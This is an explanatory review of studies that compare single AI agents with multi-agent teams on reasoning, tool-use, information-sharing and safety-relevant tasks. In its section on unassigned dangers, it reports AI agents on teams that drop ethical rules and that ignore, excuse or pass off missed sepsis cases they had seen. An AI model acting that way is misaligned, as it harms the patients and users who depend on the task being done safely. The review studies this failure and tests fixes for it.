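Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams that had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested both without documents on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers carried them out in turn, and an aggregator wrote the answer. Other teams worked on subtasks in parallel, took roles such as solver and skeptic, debated, or formed an ensemble, in which agents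 answered independently and a judge chose among their answers.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for four models on both sets of questions.

| System | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

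A limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent led every team by at least three points, but with a limit of 10,000, three of the teams were within a point of it. Those three teams used more tokens than the single agent, which was possible because the limit is only a maximum. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens alone and 6,230 in an ensemble.

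The single agent did not always score highest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. Asking the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from debate's score.

The sequential team most closely resembles a handoff. Each worker saw the original question, the plan and the earlier workers' outputs, but not their private reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in a team member's reasoning but was missing from the team's final reply. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in nine of the 72.

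### Damaging the context

Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up with a single agent when it uses its context poorly. To test this, they let Qwen3-30B reason about MuSiQue questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens, then damaged its written reasoning before it answered. They deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or inserted irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

| Damage to the reasoning | One agent | Sequential team |
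|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team clearly outperformed the single agent only when random words replaced 70% of the reasoning. The single agent still led when 30% of the words were deleted, masked or replaced. The team may have held up better because each worker wrote an undamaged output for the next.

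This is weak evidence about long contexts, because the questions were short and the damage affected the model's own reasoning, not a document it had to read. The irrelevant sentences most resemble the competing text in a real archive, and they hardly affected the single agent.

### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested tool-using agents in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and system, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The systems were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, members debate. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct contact between members.

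The table shows the single agents' average score and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
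| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps, which are looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

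The average change across all team results was −0.3%. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent scored above about 45%, because the losses from coordination then exceeded the possible gains. Workbench was an exception, where decentralized teams improved on a single-agent score of 62.9%. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench results rest on 20 tasks per combination, too few to trust small differences.

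Coordination sharply increased the number of turns per task. A single agent took about seven turns, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44, all with the same total reasoning budget. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents and more in larger teams, though this doesn't measure accuracy.

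Kim and colleagues counted errors in which an agent failed to use something already established earlier in the task. The rate was 16% to 25% at baseline and 8% in centralized teams, where a coordinator combined the results. This goes against the expectation that a single agent is better at keeping track of facts. The runs averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens, so a second look can help even when the context isn't enormous.

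### Facts divided among copies

In those tests the team could usually find whatever a single agent could. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) deliberately divided the facts among the agents, using a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they all have favor the wrong destinations. Each agent also has one fact of its own, such as the river's level just below the bridge or an upstream dam's plan to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no agent knows that the others have different information.

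Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Agents in teams could use a fact once someone mentioned it, but they rarely asked what others knew and settled on the facts everyone already had.

Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to groups of people as well.

| Condition | People | GPT-4.1 |
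|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The model was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts but worse at getting facts from its copies. The 65 tasks exaggerate the problem compared with ordinary work, because the researchers kept most of them only if GPT-4.1 nearly always failed without the missing facts. Still, the loss occurred in handoffs between identical models with a common goal, and a structured way of communicating reduced it substantially.

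### A danger nobody is assigned to check

A team can also fail because nobody looks for a problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well, partly because members working on narrow subtasks dropped the rules that applied to the whole task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause.

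In the main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to reach 95%. Treating 27 and discharging the rest already costs $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

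Either a single agent built the whole program, or a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five for Opus 4.1, and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behavior alone or in one team therefore did not reliably predict its behavior in another team.

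Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer missed cases. Those who did discover the problem more often ignored it, excused it or left it to someone else. The single agent's lead averaged 24.1 points across the five models, but shrank to 3.9 after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. The same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap in the news task, so most of that gap must have come from something else.

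The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead could change any part of the program. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, and did little to make them test more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All the models were Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently.

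In the sepsis failures, often no agent had the missing fact to pass on, so handoff loss does not describe them well. Attention loss fits somewhat better when a programmer saw the missed cases and carried on, but this was usually because the problem lay outside the assigned subtask. Staying within the subtask is sensible for an agent that follows instructions, but when every agent does so, none of them protects the overall task from such problems.

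### The firm with one mind

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025) that future AI firms will avoid most of the losses that human firms suffer. He imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers. The copies would have the same judgment and goals, so no manager would pursue a private interest. A central version would learn from everything the copies saw. The copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

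The argument is most persuasive against the causes of the Columbia failure. Identical copies have no careers to protect and use words the same way. A manager limited only by the supply of chips could study the full analysis instead of hearing a summary. If a copy can send everything it knows, M contains all of C and the data processing inequality becomes an equality. Today's teams of copies communicate in text and have limited abilities, so their failures don't refute a forecast about much more capable systems. Patel gave the picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

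The objection based on limited attention is that even a perfect copy of a message has to be read. If a million copies of the model each sent the central mind 10,000 tokens a day, it would receive ten billion, enough to fill a million-token window 10,000 times. It would have to search them, summarize them or absorb them into its parameters, and both searching and summarizing can lose details. Patel suggests explicit summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model's parameters, and expects the central mind to absorb knowledge far more efficiently than Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. But a model can learn general patterns without remembering a particular warning. Patel also concedes in a footnote that a bottleneck may be useful because it forces the sender to compress information into insight.

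Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turned this reply into a calculation. They model a job as a chain of steps, each of which can fail, and measure loss as the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success, so that the losses from separate steps add up. Each step adds k tokens to a single agent's context, and each token raises the loss per step by λ. A chain of fresh agents avoids this growth, but every handoff adds a loss h and a summary of s tokens. If each agent does one step, the chain wins when the number of steps L satisfies

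L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

For an invented bookkeeping job, Anchan and Sen set k at 400, s at 300, λ at 0.000005 and h at 0.02. The right side is then 21.5, so one agent should handle up to 21 transactions and a chain should handle more. If h rises to 0.05, the chain does better only from 52 transactions up. If accuracy doesn't fall with length, λ is zero and the single agent does better at any length, which is the case the data processing inequality describes.

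They then measured the losses for a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on computer-generated ledgers in which some entries referred to earlier ones. The more general version of the formula, applied to those losses, predicted a crossover at ten transactions. Chains of agents that each did five steps beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, as predicted. No ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, so the experiment didn't test whether the single agent wins below the crossover.

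Whether to divide the work also depends on which errors are counted. When the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text, it got the sum wrong about 6% of the time, the same as with no added text, so the arithmetic alone gave no reason to use more than one agent. But the model left out the required answer line in 25.5% of replies, up from none without the added text.

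In Anchan and Sen's model, one agent that clears its context and continues from a summary has exactly the same gains and losses as a chain of agents, so the benefit comes from the fresh context, not from adding agents. A handoff can have almost no downside when the full state is small, as in a million-step puzzle they cite, where each agent received the position of every disk.

### What one agent lacks

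The table separates the features of human teams by whether a single agent or a team of copies shares them.

| Feature | One agent | Team of copies | Team of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival interests | No | No, if they share a goal | Often |
| Rank | No | Only through assigned roles | Usually |
| Different vocabularies | No | Little | Often |
| Gaps between assignments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries in place of evidence | After compaction | Yes | Yes |
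| A second reader | No | Yes, with similar errors | Yes, with more varied errors |

Rival interests, rank and different vocabularies mostly do harm, and a single agent avoids them. It also has nobody to catch its mistakes. How much a second reader would help depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose each misses a problem 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Anchan and Sen's simplest model of shared errors gives

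P(both miss) = ρε + (1 − ρ)ε²

where ε is each reader's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the problem 5.5% of the time, and with perfect correlation the second reader is useless.

In Tran and Kiela's counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 33.1% of the 1,175 questions correctly and the sequential team 28.7%. At least one of the two was right on 39.2% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 52%. Some overlap is expected because some questions are hard for any system, but it is also rough evidence that a second attempt by the same model may add little variety.

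In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing different models in a team. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored about two points higher.

A checker that starts with a fresh context might share fewer of the writer's errors than one that has followed the whole job. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but did not test it. The checker would also need to recognize the better answer, which is a separate skill. In Tran and Kiela's ensembles, a judge chose among several independent attempts, but at 1,000 thinking tokens the ensembles did 8.5 points worse than a single agent.
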